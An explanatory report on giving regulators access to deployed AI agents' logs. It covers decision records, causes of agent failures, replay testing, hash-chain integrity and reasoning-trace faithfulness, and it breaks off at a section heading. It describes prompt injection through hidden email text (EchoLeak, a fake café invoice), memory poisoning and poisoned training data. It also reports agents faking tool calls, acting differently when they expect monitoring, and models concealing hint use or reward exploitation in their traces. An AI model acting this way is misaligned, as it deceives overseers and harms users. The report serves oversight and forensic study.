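# Regulators' direct access to the logs and decision records of deployed AI agents

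## What are an agent's logs, and what would direct access to them mean?

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a task by taking actions through software tools, with little or no human approval of each step. Companies use agents to write software and run parts of their business, and individuals use them for errands. An agent's logs are the records that the software around it can keep of its inputs, its outputs and its actions on other systems as it works. Private firms hold these logs, and a public authority that wants to know what an agent did relies largely on what those firms report. Direct access would mean that the authority reads or searches the logs itself while the agent is in use. *Visibility into AI Agents* (Chan, 2024) made an early case for collecting and sharing such information, on the grounds that agents work under limited supervision, so the risks they create may go unnoticed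 for a long time.

### One order, step by step

Suppose a café chain uses an agent to keep its stockroom full, and one night the count of oat milk drops below the chain's minimum. The model, the trained network that produces text, cannot read a database or move money by itself. Ordinary program code around it, called the scaffolding, does that. The scaffolding assembles the model's input from the chain's standing instructions, the stock count and the suppliers' price lists. In its working, the model then writes that the usual supplier has run out, that another can deliver on Thursday, and that sixty crates will last two weeks. This text is called the reasoning trace, or chain of thought.

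Next the model produces a tool call, which is a request to an outside program, in this case the supplier's ordering system. The scaffolding sends the request and feeds the confirmation back to the model. An invoice for €1,900 arrives by email, and the model produces a second tool call, this time to the bank. The chain has set a limit of €1,000 on unsupervised payments, so the scaffolding holds this call until a manager taps "approve".

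The activity log is the time-stamped record of all these inputs, outputs and tool calls. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) recommends that firms log each component separately, including the scaffolding's filters and parsers as well as the model. If the model wrote the right account number and a parser garbled it, a log of the model alone would lead investigators to blame the wrong component.

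Now suppose that the invoice was a fake and the €1,900 went to a fraudster. Of that night's records, an investigator mainly needs those that show the instruction behind this payment, the email the agent relied on, the permission it had, and what the manager saw before approving. A record that ties these together is a decision record. *A Three-Pillar Governance Framework for Safe and Trustworthy AI Agents* (2026) describes similar records called "decision journals", which hold the context, reasoning traces, input sources and resulting actions, along with any human approvals and overrides.

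Most logging software does not produce a decision record by default. *Agent Security Meets Regulatory Reality* (2026), a paper on consumer finance, reports that most agent frameworks log enough for debugging, but that in a production deployment none had a built-in record of each decision good enough to support the explanation a lender owes a rejected customer. Part of the difficulty is that one decision may involve several agents. For example, one fetches documents, another draws conclusions from them, and a third combines the results.

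### Who holds which part

The café chain is the deployer, the organisation that puts the agent to use. If it runs the scaffolding itself, it has the instructions, the activity log and the manager's approval. If it rents a finished agent from another company, the company that runs the service may hold much of that instead. Chan treats whoever runs the agent as the natural source of information, because that company tends to have access to all of the agent's inputs and outputs.

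The developer, the company that trained the model, holds the model's internals, its training data and the history of changes to it. It may also keep customers' inputs and the model's outputs, though often not for long. According to Ezell and colleagues, as of May 2025 Anthropic stored inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and for up to two years if it had detected a breach of its usage policies. Anthropic and OpenAI also offered approved customers agreements under which they stored nothing by default.

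Other parties hold further pieces of the record. The cloud host, whose machines run the scaffolding, can measure how much computing power the chain uses and may physically store the log, whether or not it can read the contents. The tool operators, here the supplier and the bank, have their own records of each transaction, including things the agent never saw, such as who opened the account that received the money. The user may be the only one who knows which accounts and permissions the agent had. Ezell and colleagues give the example of a web-browsing agent whose log consists of screenshots, which may not reveal that somebody accepted a data-collection policy in an earlier session. When a person runs an agent on their own hardware, a log exists only if that person keeps one.

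Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026), in *Regulating AI Agents*, call this the "many-hands problem", in which knowledge and control are so scattered that no participant has a complete view. They find the gap widest for tool operators, who are often neither model providers nor system providers under the EU's AI Act, so their cooperation depends mainly on contracts. Solozobov (2026), in *Governed Auditable Decisioning Under Uncertainty*, reaches a similar conclusion from a theoretical comparison of types of decision system. A rule-based system produces most of a usable decision record because of how it is built, whereas an agent's evidence is fragmented from the start.

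*AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (Dehghantanha and Homayoun, 2026) describes a scenario that shows how much access matters to a regulator. A financial advice firm uses an agent built on another company's model. Over several weeks the agent steers clients towards a fraudulent product, then triggers an unauthorised transaction. The firm can compare logs, prompts and tool calls and rerun the parts it controls, but only the developer can look inside the model to test whether poisoned training data caused the behaviour. Unless the firm or the developer cooperates, the regulator sees only the harmful outputs. It then has to infer the cause by probing the system from outside or building a stand-in for it, and can be much less confident in the answer.

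The scenario is invented, and Dehghantanha and Homayoun say that real access is patchier than these three positions suggest. Still, it gives a fair idea of what a regulator could learn from direct access to a deployer's logs. The regulator would see roughly what the advice firm sees, but not the inside of the model, which holds the evidence for some causes, such as poisoned training data.

### Degrees of access

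Several arrangements fall between no access and a live view. They differ in who chooses what the regulator sees and how soon the regulator sees it.

| Arrangement | Who chooses what the regulator sees | How soon |
|---|---|---|
| Duty to keep records | Nobody: the firm stores logs and the regulator sees none of them | Never, without some further power |
| Incident report | The firm, which writes the account | After the firm has noticed the incident and judged it reportable |
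| Production on request | The regulator names the records; the firm finds them and hands them over | After the request, at the pace of the firm's search |
| Inspection on the firm's premises | The inspectors, within the systems and staff they can reach | During the visit, or at any time if inspectors work there permanently |
| Direct search | The regulator, within whatever the firm has logged | Whenever the regulator runs a search |
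| Continuous feed | Whoever wrote the specification of the feed | As the agent acts, or in regular batches |

A duty to keep records does not help the regulator by itself, but every other arrangement depends on it. The AI Act imposes this duty for high-risk systems from December 2027 at the earliest. *Agentic process evidence* (2026) notes that providers and deployers each have to keep only the logs under their own control, for at least six months, and that the Act does not specify what the log of an agent's session should look like. A firm can therefore comply and still have little useful evidence to give a regulator. *From Runtime Records to Legal Findings* (2026) makes this point about human oversight, noting that a bare log may satisfy part of the recording duty without giving overseers the information they need to reach a decision.

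Even a well-designed incident-reporting scheme lets the firm decide first which lines of the logs are relevant. Ezell and colleagues would have the firm report the exact model version, a description of the tools and a redacted activity log. The redaction is reasonable because the logs are full of personal data, and the firm would keep the complete logs in case investigators ask for them.

Production on request lets the regulator decide what to ask for, but it works only if the regulator knows enough to ask and the records still exist. If the café chain's real supplier first complains about the unpaid bill after 45 days, a developer with a 30-day limit has probably deleted its copy, and the regulator would have to rely on whatever the chain kept.

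The best-known model for inspection is banking. Government examiners work permanently inside large American banks, with access to systems and staff, as banking regulation specialist Julie Andersen Hill explains in 凤凰网's *Anthropic提议引入“银行式监管”，专家：评估员无权叫停AI* (2026), a Chinese account of a CNBC report. In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, cited this precedent when he proposed placing outside safety evaluators inside AI companies, and Anthropic granted such evaluators permanent access (Nolan, *Anthropic grants outside evaluators permanent access to the company*, 2026). Hill was unimpressed by the comparison because the evaluators could investigate and publish but not compel anything. If the company picked them and controlled what they could see, she thought the arrangement would look much like an internal compliance department. Evaluators working inside a company therefore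 don't have direct access if the company still decides what they can see.

Direct search removes that filter. A regulator that suspects an account belongs to the fraudster could search all the logs it can access for payments agents made to that account, without telling the firms which account it was looking for. The search would still miss anything the firms didn't log.

A continuous feed is the fastest arrangement, but it may not be the most complete, because somebody has to specify in advance which fields it carries. A feed of amounts and account numbers could flag the €1,900 payment within minutes but would contain nothing about the fake email behind it. Still, Chan suggests that in some cases it may be enough to know that an agent used a certain tool, without the precise inputs and outputs.

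### Why tests before release cannot stand in for access

An agent's behaviour depends on the tools, data and instructions it meets in use, so regulators cannot easily establish before release how it will behave. If they could, they would have much less need to read its logs afterwards. Gardhouse and colleagues describe a small case similar to the café chain's. Anthropic had its model Claude run an office vending machine, choosing stock and setting prices to make a profit. It lost money, selling metal cubes below cost and giving steep discounts to employees who asked. Months later Anthropic tried again with improved models and a second agent as "CEO", and the system did much better in the company's own offices. When the same system was then used in the offices of the *Wall Street Journal*, it lost more than $1,000, gave away a PlayStation 5 and ordered live fish.

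A tester who had seen only the second run in Anthropic's offices would have passed the system. One vending machine is weak evidence, but the same problem can arise in other systems. Chan notes that new safety problems can emerge when users give a system new tools, which no developer can fully anticipate. Albert Ziegler, whose team at the security company XBOW evaluates models before release, describes the same limit on testing in the report by 凤凰网. Outside tests can show whether a model can carry out a dangerous task. To judge whether the whole system is dangerous, an evaluator may need its instructions, tools, permissions and logs of attempted actions. Even then, a serious risk may appear only under a combination of conditions that the evaluator never triggered. Gardhouse and colleagues also cite research indicating that agents can appear to follow instructions when they expect monitoring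 and act differently when they do not.

All this shows that somebody has to look at agents in use, but it does not settle the disputed question of whether that must be a public authority.

### The case for direct access and the case against

Supporters of direct access point to the problems with relying on firms. Ezell and colleagues observe that developers have poor incentives to share some of what they find in their own investigations, and that outsiders cannot check the analysis. They give the example of EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot that let an attacker extract confidential data by sending an email with hidden instructions. Microsoft fixed the flaw, but the public notices left out the details needed to pinpoint how and why the agent complied. Gardhouse and colleagues point out that the AI Act relies largely on reports made before a product reaches the market, which may be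 accurate when written but miss what the agent later does. Even a firm that conceals nothing may fail to notice a problem. If the fraudster sends the same fake invoice to two hundred companies, each loses €1,900 and has no cause for alarm. Only someone who can compare their logs would see that the losses come from a single fraud.

Opponents reply that the same reach makes the power dangerous. An agent that shops, pays and answers mail for someone leaves a detailed record of that person's life, and Chan, who favours more visibility, warns that those who collect such information could use it for excessive surveillance. Logs can also contain passwords and access keys, so a regulator's copy of them, or its direct connection to a firm's systems, gives intruders another target. Hill says that constant supervision in banking is expensive and may give large companies, which can afford it, an advantage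 over smaller rivals. Direct access may also make it less clear who is responsible when something goes wrong, since a deployer whose payment records went to the authority every night could argue that the authority had the same chance to spot the fraud. Bank examiners did not prevent major failures despite their access, and critics have often accused them afterwards of being too close to the banks they supervised.

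## What must be recorded to reconstruct why an agent acted?

A regulator with direct access to an agent's logs can learn only what those logs contain. In the case of the café chain, whose agent paid €1,900 on a fake invoice, it is easiest to establish what happened, because the agent's tool calls and the bank's records show the amount, the account and the time. To establish what the agent was given, an investigator needs the complete text that the model received that night, including the email with the invoice. It is harder still to establish what caused the agent to pay, because even if the email contains a suspicious line, the agent might have paid without it.

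### Where an agent's failures come from

Ezell and colleagues propose a framework for finding causes. They adapt it from the study of human error in fields such as aviation, where investigators trace an accident back from the pilot's mistake to the working conditions, supervision and organisation behind it. Their categories for agents are system factors, contextual factors and cognitive errors.

System factors are the parts of an agent that stay the same wherever it runs. They include the training data, training methods, scaffolding and system prompt (the developer's standing instructions to the model). A flaw in any of them can affect every user at once. In May 2025, a change to the system prompt of xAI's chatbot Grok led it to bring up an alleged "white genocide" in South Africa in unrelated conversations. Even developers can struggle to identify the cause of such problems. When an update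 in April 2025 made OpenAI's GPT-4o overly flattering, OpenAI could only hypothesize that several changes, each of which had looked beneficial, may have caused the problem in combination.

Contextual factors are specific to each job: how the user worded the task, which tools the agent had and what information it received. Ezell and colleagues give the example of a customer support agent that normally looks up a shopper's past orders but gives generic advice when it reaches a limit on the number of lookups.

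Cognitive errors are flaws in how the agent handled the information it had. The framework sorts them by the step that failed, and a failure at any of the four steps could have let the fake invoice through. The agent might have overlooked that the account number was new (observation), or noticed it without connecting it to fraud (understanding). It might have made the connection but put prompt payment first (decision-making), or decided to hold the payment and then issued the wrong command (action execution). The labels describe errors visible in an agent's outputs and behaviour, and Ezell and colleagues do not assume that agents think as people do.

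The cognitive error is the most immediate cause of the harm, but system and contextual factors produce it, so "the agent misunderstood the email" is only the start of an explanation. Tracing the error to those factors also shows who could prevent the next one. The café chain can reword its instructions, but only the developer can retrain the model.

### Which records bear on which cause

Ezell and colleagues then match causes to evidence, which they sort into activity logs, system documentation and access, and information about tools. The table below is a condensed version of theirs.

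| Record | What it helps to identify |
|---|---|
| User's instructions; emails, web pages and other outside information | Contextual factors |
| System prompt; logs of the scaffolding's components | Mainly system factors |
| Reasoning traces; the model's outputs and actions; timestamps and identifiers | All three |
| System documentation, change logs and artifacts such as scaffolding code | System factors |
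| Model version, random seed and other settings; access to the model itself | All three, chiefly by letting investigators reconstruct the incident |
| Each tool's version, access requirements, stored data, state and errors | Contextual factors |

An activity log alone therefore leaves gaps. It may show that the agent began to handle invoices differently in June, but the investigator needs the developer's change log to learn that a new model version arrived that month. Many activity logs also omit some facts about tools. Ezell and colleagues want firms to record the state of a tool, such as the contents of a shopping cart, before, during and after the agent used it. They also want firms to record whether the agent gained access with the user's password, with the developer's credentials or through an account it had opened itself.

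*Beyond Predictable Paths* (Pustozerova, Bagdasarian and colleagues, 2026) draws on 23 experts from universities and industry to work out what a report should contain after an attack on an agent. Because an attacker may tamper with an agent's memory or get in through another agent, the paper adds to the list all memory reads and writes, the messages between agents, and the chain of delegation back to whoever started the task. It also recommends reporting both the tools available and the tools used, and both the autonomy the agent could have had and the autonomy it had at the time.

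Part of the explanation may lie outside the software. Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance*, argue that investigators also need the organisational context, including a firm's documented safeguards, its approval routes and the changes it made after deployment. If the café chain had raised its limit on unsupervised payments shortly before the fraud, the agent's log would show the new limit but not who chose it or why.

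### The fake invoice, explained five ways

Suppose the investigator has all these records for the night of the payment. Five explanations are plausible, and the records would look different under each.

| Explanation | Record that would support it | Record that would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| The email contained hidden instructions | The original email with its invisible text, and a model input that includes this text | A complete model input without it |
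| The chain's order was ambiguous | The instructions in force that night, if they said "pay suppliers promptly" and nothing about checks | Instructions that plainly ruled out the payment |
| A tool gave a faulty reply | A reply in the agent's log that the invoice matched an order, when the accounting system holds no such match | A correct reply, or no call to that tool |
| A recent model update changed the agent's behaviour | A new version number, and logs of similar invoices that the old version had held back | The same version and settings as before |
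| The agent had excessive permissions | The list of permissions and the credential that the agent used for the payment | A record that the spending limit stopped the payment until a manager approved it |

The investigator needs both the original email and a separate record of the model's input. The manager can't see white text on a white background, but a program can still extract it. A filter in the scaffolding might then have removed the text before it reached the model. With only the email, the investigator would know that somebody attempted an attack, but not whether the hidden text reached the model.

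Permissions show why the payment could go through, but not why the agent tried to make it. In the café case the €1,000 limit worked, and the payment went out because a manager tapped "approve". The investigator therefore needs to know what the manager's screen showed. If it showed the supplier's name and the amount but left out the new account number, the manager had little chance of catching the fraud.

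Several of these explanations may be true together. A hidden instruction may have succeeded because the chain's order was vague and the scaffolding had no filter. It is also possible that none of them is true. Dehghantanha and Homayoun insist that investigators also consider whether the system produced a harmful result without being attacked or malfunctioning. Here somebody did send a fake, but it might have been an ordinary forgery, good enough to fool a careful bookkeeper, with no attack on the agent itself.

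### What the public could not learn about EchoLeak

EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, shows how much an investigator can learn without such records. The attack was known to be an indirect prompt injection, in which the attacker puts instructions into material the agent will read while working. The user did not have to click on anything.

Ezell and colleagues applied their framework to the public information. They identified two system factors: Copilot's scaffolding failed to filter out the malicious input and failed to stop confidential data from leaving. They could not say why, because Microsoft has not published the scaffolding's design. As for contextual factors, they knew that Copilot had access to an inbox containing a malicious email, but not much about which wordings would trigger the failure. They also could not tell whether the cognitive error was that Copilot failed to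 distinguish the hidden commands from its user's requests, or that it identified them as malicious and complied anyway.

The right repair depends on which explanation is correct. The model may need clearer marking of untrusted text if it cannot distinguish an email from an order, or different training if it can but complies anyway. To decide between the explanations, Ezell and colleagues would want the email as Copilot took it in, the intermediate prompts, the outputs and the reasoning traces, along with the documentation and change logs for Microsoft's defences, including the later fix. Without these records, outsiders know that Microsoft patched the flaw but have little basis for judging whether the patch fixes the cause or only blocks the one attack that researchers had reported.

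### Replay, and changing one thing at a time

Even complete records show only possible causes. Investigators can test these through replay, by running the same agent version again on the recorded inputs. According to Dehghantanha and Homayoun, the result may depend on the model version, the settings, the random seed, how the input is processed before it reaches the model, the state of the tools and of any documents the agent searches, and how requests are routed between models. For the café chain, investigators would have to restore the stock count, the price lists and the inbox as they stood that night. They would also connect the agent to a simulated bank that returns the recorded replies, so that no money moves.

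An agent can act differently when it is replayed from the same records. A language model calculates a probability for each possible next piece of text and usually draws one at random. A setting called temperature controls how often it departs from the most likely choice, and the random seed determines the sequence of draws. Even with the same seed, the chips that run the model can round numbers slightly differently depending on what else they are processing. A small difference early in the text, such as "check the account" instead of "pay the account", can lead to a different action.

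One replay therefore proves little, and investigators have to compare how often the agent pays under different conditions. To test whether a hidden line in the email caused the payment, they run the night many times as recorded and many times with only that line removed. The effect of the line is the difference between two probabilities:

effect = P(payment with the line) − P(payment without the line)

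Suppose the agent pays in 82 of 100 runs when the email includes the line and in 9 of 100 when it doesn't. The estimated effect is 73 percentage points, with a margin of error of about 9 points. A single run of each version would have shown payment with the line and no payment without it only about three times in four. Careful investigators would also remove a harmless line of the same length to check whether any change to the email has a similar effect.

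The same method can show that two causes worked together. Suppose the investigators restore the hidden line but reword the chain's order so that the agent may pay only into accounts already on file, and the agent then pays in 11 of 100 runs. In that case, neither the hidden line nor the vague order was enough by itself to make payment likely, and correcting either would have prevented most such payments. The investigators could also test the effect of an update by running the same inputs on the previous model version, but only if the developer still has it and is willing to run it.

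Such tests measure the agent's tendency, but the investigator wants to know why it paid on one particular night. With these invented numbers, the agent would sometimes have paid without the hidden line, but at least 73 of every 82 payments made with the line present (89%) would not have happened without it. This is strong evidence, but not proof, that the line caused the agent to pay the café's €1,900.

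Replay also becomes less faithful as soon as a run departs from the record. If the agent asks the supplier to confirm its bank details after the line is removed, no recorded reply exists. The investigators have to invent one, so the result depends partly on what they invent.

### How sure an investigator can be

Dehghantanha and Homayoun reach a verdict for each investigator in their invented case of the financial advice agent that steered clients towards a fraudulent product. They call the developer's view of the model's internals white-box access, the firm's view of prompts, logs and tool calls grey-box access, and the regulator's view from outside black-box access.

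The advice firm suspects a corrupted entry in the document collection the agent searches, but finds in tests that this entry alone does not reproduce the behaviour. It confirms from its logs that the transaction checks ran as configured. The firm can thus narrow down the causes, and Dehghantanha and Homayoun rate its finding as medium confidence. The developer traces the behaviour to poisoned examples in the data used to fine-tune the model, and they rate this finding as high confidence. The regulator builds a substitute model and shows that the harmful behaviour is systematic, but cannot tell whether the cause lies in the model or in its inputs. They rate its conclusion as low confidence.

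Direct access to a deployer's logs amounts to grey-box access. It would help a regulator most when the cause appears in the logs, as with a hidden instruction or a faulty tool reply. Even white-box access does not guarantee that a regulator will find the cause, because methods for tracing behaviour to training examples are often approximate in large models, and other investigators may struggle to reproduce the results.

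By the time the regulator in the scenario investigates, the developer has updated the model, and the regulator has only the version names that others reported. It cannot show that the model it is testing is the one that caused the harm. Dehghantanha and Homayoun therefore call for "model version attestation", a verifiable, time-stamped link between an action and the exact model version, configuration and documents behind it. They say investigators still lack this. The AI Act's record-keeping rules point towards it but do not define it.

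Official report forms barely convey such differences in confidence. Sidhu and colleagues compared several and found that the European Commission's template has open-ended questions about what went wrong and the likely cause, and leaves the definitive root cause to a final report. The OECD's framework offers categories from the start, such as human error, intentional misuse and overreliance. Sidhu and colleagues would have firms mark each answer as known, estimated or unknown. A regulator comparing a firm's report with its logs could then see which statements to check first.

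### Where the records run out

Shared credentials can hide which agent acted. Suppose the café chain's agent hands work to sub-agents, one of which reads the mail while another pays the bills. If both use the same key to the bank account, the bank's records show a single customer, and an investigator cannot tell from them which sub-agent sent the €1,900. Pustozerova and colleagues would record the identity behind every tool call, and whether the agent was using a particular person's permissions or its own. The order of events can also be lost, because sub-agents may run in parallel on machines whose clocks are not synchronized. Identifying the sub-agent that paid does not always explain the failure, because each part may have worked as intended and the failure may have arisen only from the way they interacted.

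Memory creates a different kind of gap, because many agents save notes in one session and use them in a later one. An attacker could send an email in March saying that a supplier has changed its bank account, wait for the agent to save this as a fact, and send the invoice in October. The October log would show a routine payment to the account on file. To find the attack, the investigator needs to know when the agent wrote the note and on what basis. Pustozerova and colleagues point out that the AI Act does not specifically require logs to record memory writes. Its six-month minimum for keeping logs may also run out before anybody recognises an attack built up in small steps. In this example, the record of the March email could lawfully be deleted before the October payment.

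Reasoning traces can be missing for commercial reasons. The developer may withhold the full trace from its customers or pass on only a summary. The deployer's log then contains no more than the summary, and neither does a regulator's view of that log. This matters most for questions like the one that EchoLeak left open, since a summary could easily omit the sentence in which the model identified an instruction as suspicious. Pustozerova and colleagues want firms to save everything the model writes while reasoning, but where the developer withholds it, only the developer can do so. (Whether even a full trace gives the real reasons for an action is a separate problem.)

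Some logs are complete but hard to interpret. An agent that operates a web browser may log its clicks as screen positions. Pustozerova and colleagues note that such a record means little until somebody works out that the click landed on a button marked "approve". A regulator searching thousands of logs for approved payments would miss one recorded only as a click position.

Finally, the records may no longer exist. Dehghantanha and Homayoun rank the evidence by how quickly it disappears:

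1. The working memory of the chips that run the model, which the next request may overwrite
2. The assembled input, meaning everything the model received for one step
3. Network traffic and tool calls in transit
4. The memory of the computer that runs the scaffolding
5. Logs of requests and responses
6. The collection of documents that the agent searches
7. Saved records of the agent's actions and its long-term memory
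8. The model itself
9. The training data and the history of how the developer made the model

An investigator who arrives a week later can recover the items at the top of this list only if someone had set up logging beforehand. The assembled input is the most serious loss, because a faithful replay is impossible without it, and it disappears with the request unless someone saves it. The evidence at the bottom of the list is durable, but the developer usually holds it. Dehghantanha and Homayoun conclude that the party first affected by an incident often has the least access to the evidence that best explains it.

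How long to keep logs depends partly on how incidents are discovered. Sidhu and colleagues cite a study of generative AI cloud services in which people, rather than automated monitors, reported 38.3% of incidents. Logs therefore have to last until someone notices a problem. Ezell and colleagues suggest a default period that firms extend when an investigation begins. They also suggest keeping logs longer from the start for agents that do riskier work, such as making purchases from a user's account or helping with financial decisions. However, longer storage reduces privacy.

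### What the draft logging standards require

Two technical standards are meant to turn the AI Act's general duty to log into something engineers can build. ISO/IEC 24970, an international standard, describes logging for all kinds of AI systems. The European standard, prEN 18229-1, builds on it and ties it to the Act. A company that follows a European standard is presumed to meet the matching legal requirement, but only once the European Commission has cited the standard in the EU's Official Journal.

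Neither logging standard has reached that point. In June 2026, Smith's *Two standards, one architecture*, a newsletter article on AI standards, reported that the international text was at its final draft and that the European one had gone out for comment. DIN, the German standards institute, now lists the international text as ISO/IEC 24970:2026, but its project page, *Artificial intelligence* (2026), still lists the European version as a final draft. prEN 18229-1 is listed for publication on 30 May 2027, about six months before the first of the Act's logging duties for high-risk systems applies. A standard on quality management has moved faster. The Commission announced the standard's citation in the Official Journal on 19 October 2026, according to *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada* (2026), a report on the Spanish engineering site Ingenieros.es.

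The November 2025 draft of the international standard, ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2025), lists many things that logs can include, among them inputs, outputs, decisions, error messages and snapshots of the system's state. It also mentions handoffs between AI systems as a possible source of log data. Most of this is optional, but firms must consider risk when they choose which events to log, and must explain and justify their criteria. They must also make it possible to link related events, but only where this is necessary to manage risk, relevant to the system's purpose and technically feasible. According to the draft's introduction, developers cannot fully know what is important to log until a system is running.

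VDE's *EU AI Act* (2025) is a German engineering association's clause-by-clause summary of the draft. The information it lists for logging is mostly about malfunctions: error codes, their severity, the operation that failed, attempts to retry it and the steps to recover. It also lists timestamps, component identifiers and, where privacy permits, user identities. These records would help an investigator if the café's accounting system had crashed, but on the night of the fake invoice, the model, the bank connection and the approval button may all have worked without an error. Under the draft, user requests and their outcomes also trigger logging, so the payment would probably appear in the log. How much of the email and the model's input appeared with it would depend on what the firm had judged relevant to risk.

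The European draft, CEN's *AI trustworthiness framework*, ties the depth of logging to the possible harm. If the harm would be irreversible, for example, the provider has to keep logs until somebody can identify the harm and attribute it. This works better for slow attacks than requiring logs to be kept for a fixed number of months. But the draft defines harm as damage to health or interference with fundamental rights, and counts damage to property only where it can lead to one of these. A business's loss of €1,900 would probably not count as harm.

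The draft also sets a limited aim for the logs. In connection with the Act, it defines traceability as the ability to reconstruct enough of how a system was functioning for an authority or the provider to verify that the system matched the version placed on the market and stayed within its intended purpose. A purchasing agent that pays a convincing fake invoice could meet both conditions, and the investigator would still not know why it paid.

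## Can the records be trusted, and do an agent's stated reasons explain its actions?

An investigator who receives the café chain's log of the fake invoice has to check whether the log has been altered since the software wrote it, and whether it was accurate to begin with. Cryptography can largely settle whether it was altered, but checking its accuracy takes other evidence. Accuracy is hardest to check for the agent's reasoning trace, because no bank or supplier has a record of why the agent paid.

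### How a hash chain exposes a change

A hash function is a calculation that turns a text of any length into a short string of fixed length. The same text always gives the same string, and even a tiny change to the text gives a completely different one. With a good hash function, nobody knows a practical way to find two texts that give the same string. In a hash chain, the logging software calculates a hash for each new record from that record and the hash before it:

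h_i = H(h_{i-1} || r_i)

Here r_i is the record, h_i is its hash, H is the hash function and || joins the two pieces of text. The first record has no predecessor, so the software starts from a fixed value, h_0.

Suppose the café chain rents its agent, and the company that runs the service wants to blame the manager for the lost €1,900. It edits the second of three records so that the approval screen appears to have shown the new account number as well as the supplier and the amount. (The hashes below are invented and shortened. Real ones often have 64 characters.)

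| Original record | Stored hash | Hash recalculated after the edit |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Email arrives with an invoice for €1,900 | a41c | a41c |
| 2. Approval screen shows the supplier and the amount | 7e90 | d25b |
| 3. Manager approves the payment | 3f68 | b817 |

When the investigator recalculates the chain, the second hash comes out as d25b, but the log has 7e90. Overwriting 7e90 with d25b would not help the company, because the third hash depends on the second and would then no longer match. The same check shows if somebody has removed a record from the middle of the log, inserted one or moved one.

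### What the chain misses

A hash chain can reveal later changes to records, but not whether the records were complete or accurate when they were logged. The chain is still valid if the software never logged the approval screen, or logged an account number that the screen did not show. A company that controls the whole log can also edit a record and recalculate the hashes, or delete the last few records, without creating a mismatch.

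Digital signatures have similar limits. *Agentic process evidence*, written by two employees of the software company JFrog, proposes signed records of what coding agents did. A valid signature shows that a particular signer produced a record and that nobody has altered it since. As the paper acknowledges, a signature does not show that the record is complete or true, and it does not prevent anyone from deleting the record.

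Regularly copying the latest hash to an outside party makes a rebuilt chain detectable. If the service company had sent 3f68 to a regulator that night, its rebuilt chain would end in a different hash and the regulator would notice. The regulator would also know that a log had existed if the company later claimed to have none. It would not need to hold the log itself, and it could learn practically nothing about the contents from the hash. Software developers already use a similar service, Sigstore, which records the signatures on their programs in a log that outsiders can check. Records are protected only once the hash covering them leaves the company, so with hourly copies, the company would have up to an hour to rewrite the newest ones.

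False entries need a different remedy, which is to keep the logging out of the agent's reach. An agent that can write to its own log can put false statements there, and in July 2026 agents in an OpenAI test faked some of their tool calls. *Agentic process evidence* describes a proxy, a program that sits between the agent and its tools and records what passes between them, so the agent can't control what the log contains. Some countries require signing devices in cash registers for much the same reason. But the company still runs the proxy, and the proxy misses anything that doesn't pass through it.

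The best check on missing and false entries is a record that somebody else made for their own purposes. Suppose a bank statement shows €1,900 leaving the firm's account at a certain minute. If the agent's log has no matching tool call, the log is incomplete or something other than the agent made the payment. If the log shows a payment that the bank has no record of, the payment failed or the entry is false. Websites keep records of visits and orders, and mail providers keep records of messages, so an investigator can check much of what an agent does outside the firm in the same way. To deceive the investigator, the firm would need the bank's help or would have to forge the bank's records too.

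This check takes some work because clocks differ, banks combine or split payments, and a shared password can hide which agent used an account. It also covers only what passes between the firm and outsiders, so the bank doesn't know what the manager saw or what the model wrote before it requested the payment.

### What it would mean for a trace to be faithful

The reasoning trace fills this last gap only if the reasons it gives led to the action. In the café case, it might read: "The supplier has new bank details. The invoice is due today. I will pay it." A hash chain can show that the model wrote exactly these words that night, but not that the due date had anything to do with the payment.

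Researchers call a trace faithful if it gives the real reasons for the model's answer. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) defines a faithful trace as one that identifies all the causally important factors and correctly describes how they led to the answer. The trace need not mention every calculation inside the model, but the answer must depend on the steps it does include.

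A model processes many things in parallel, but its trace is a single sequence of text, so the trace can capture only part of what happened. Barez and colleagues describe a trace in which a model gives the long side of a triangle as 16, then continues with the correct value of 13 without mentioning the error. The final answer is correct, but following the written steps would not produce it.

### Experiments with planted hints

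The usual test is to plant a cue that will influence the model and then check whether the cue appears in the trace. In an early version from 2023, Turpin and colleagues arranged multiple-choice examples so that the correct option was always in the same position. GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 followed the pattern, and their accuracy fell by as much as 36% on questions where it pointed to a wrong answer, but the pattern never appeared in their explanations.

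Those models predate the training that teaches models to reason at length before answering. In 2025, Chen and colleagues at Anthropic tested two models with this training. They added six kinds of hint to multiple-choice questions, such as an expert's opinion or an answer key hidden in the question's data, and looked at the cases in which the hint changed the answer. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) reports that Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint in 25% of these cases and DeepSeek-R1 in 39%. The unfaithful traces were longer than the faithful ones, so detail in a trace is not evidence that it is honest. When further training taught models to exploit hints for a higher score, their traces mentioned doing so less than 2% of the time. According to *One Faithful Pass Over the Cuckoo's Nest* (2026), Chen and colleagues concluded that reading traces can flag bad behaviour but cannot rule it out.

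Young repeated the experiment on a larger scale, with 12 models that anyone can download. Each answered 498 questions once without a hint and once with each of six hints, all pointing to the same wrong answer. In 10,276 cases the model switched to that answer. In 69.7% of those cases, the trace contained an acknowledgment of the hint. The rate ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and was not clearly higher for larger models.

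How often models acknowledged a hint in their traces depended on the kind of hint: 79.4% of cases for a stolen answer key, 53.9% for a professor's opinion, and 35.5% for a claim that the model had given the same answer in an earlier conversation. If deployed agents behave similarly, an investigator is more likely to find an open rule violation in a trace than ordinary deference to somebody's view.

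These percentages are less certain than they look. Young found 74.8% for DeepSeek-R1, almost twice the 2025 figure, and attributes the difference to more explicit hints, possible updates to the model and a looser standard for what counts as acknowledgment. Young also ran each question only once per condition, so some of the switches may have been due to chance. *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure* (2026) scored the same 10,276 cases by three methods and got rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart. Barez and colleagues cite a warning that hint tests can make traces look less faithful than they are, but consider any notable amount of unfaithfulness dangerous.

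Young also compared the traces with the final answers that users see, using a cruder keyword search. About 87.5% of the traces contained words that referred to the hint, but only 28.6% of the final answers did. For OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93% and zero. This is a strong reason for a regulator to ask for the full trace, since the agent's final answer may omit an influence that is explicit in the trace.

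### When the influence arrives through a tool

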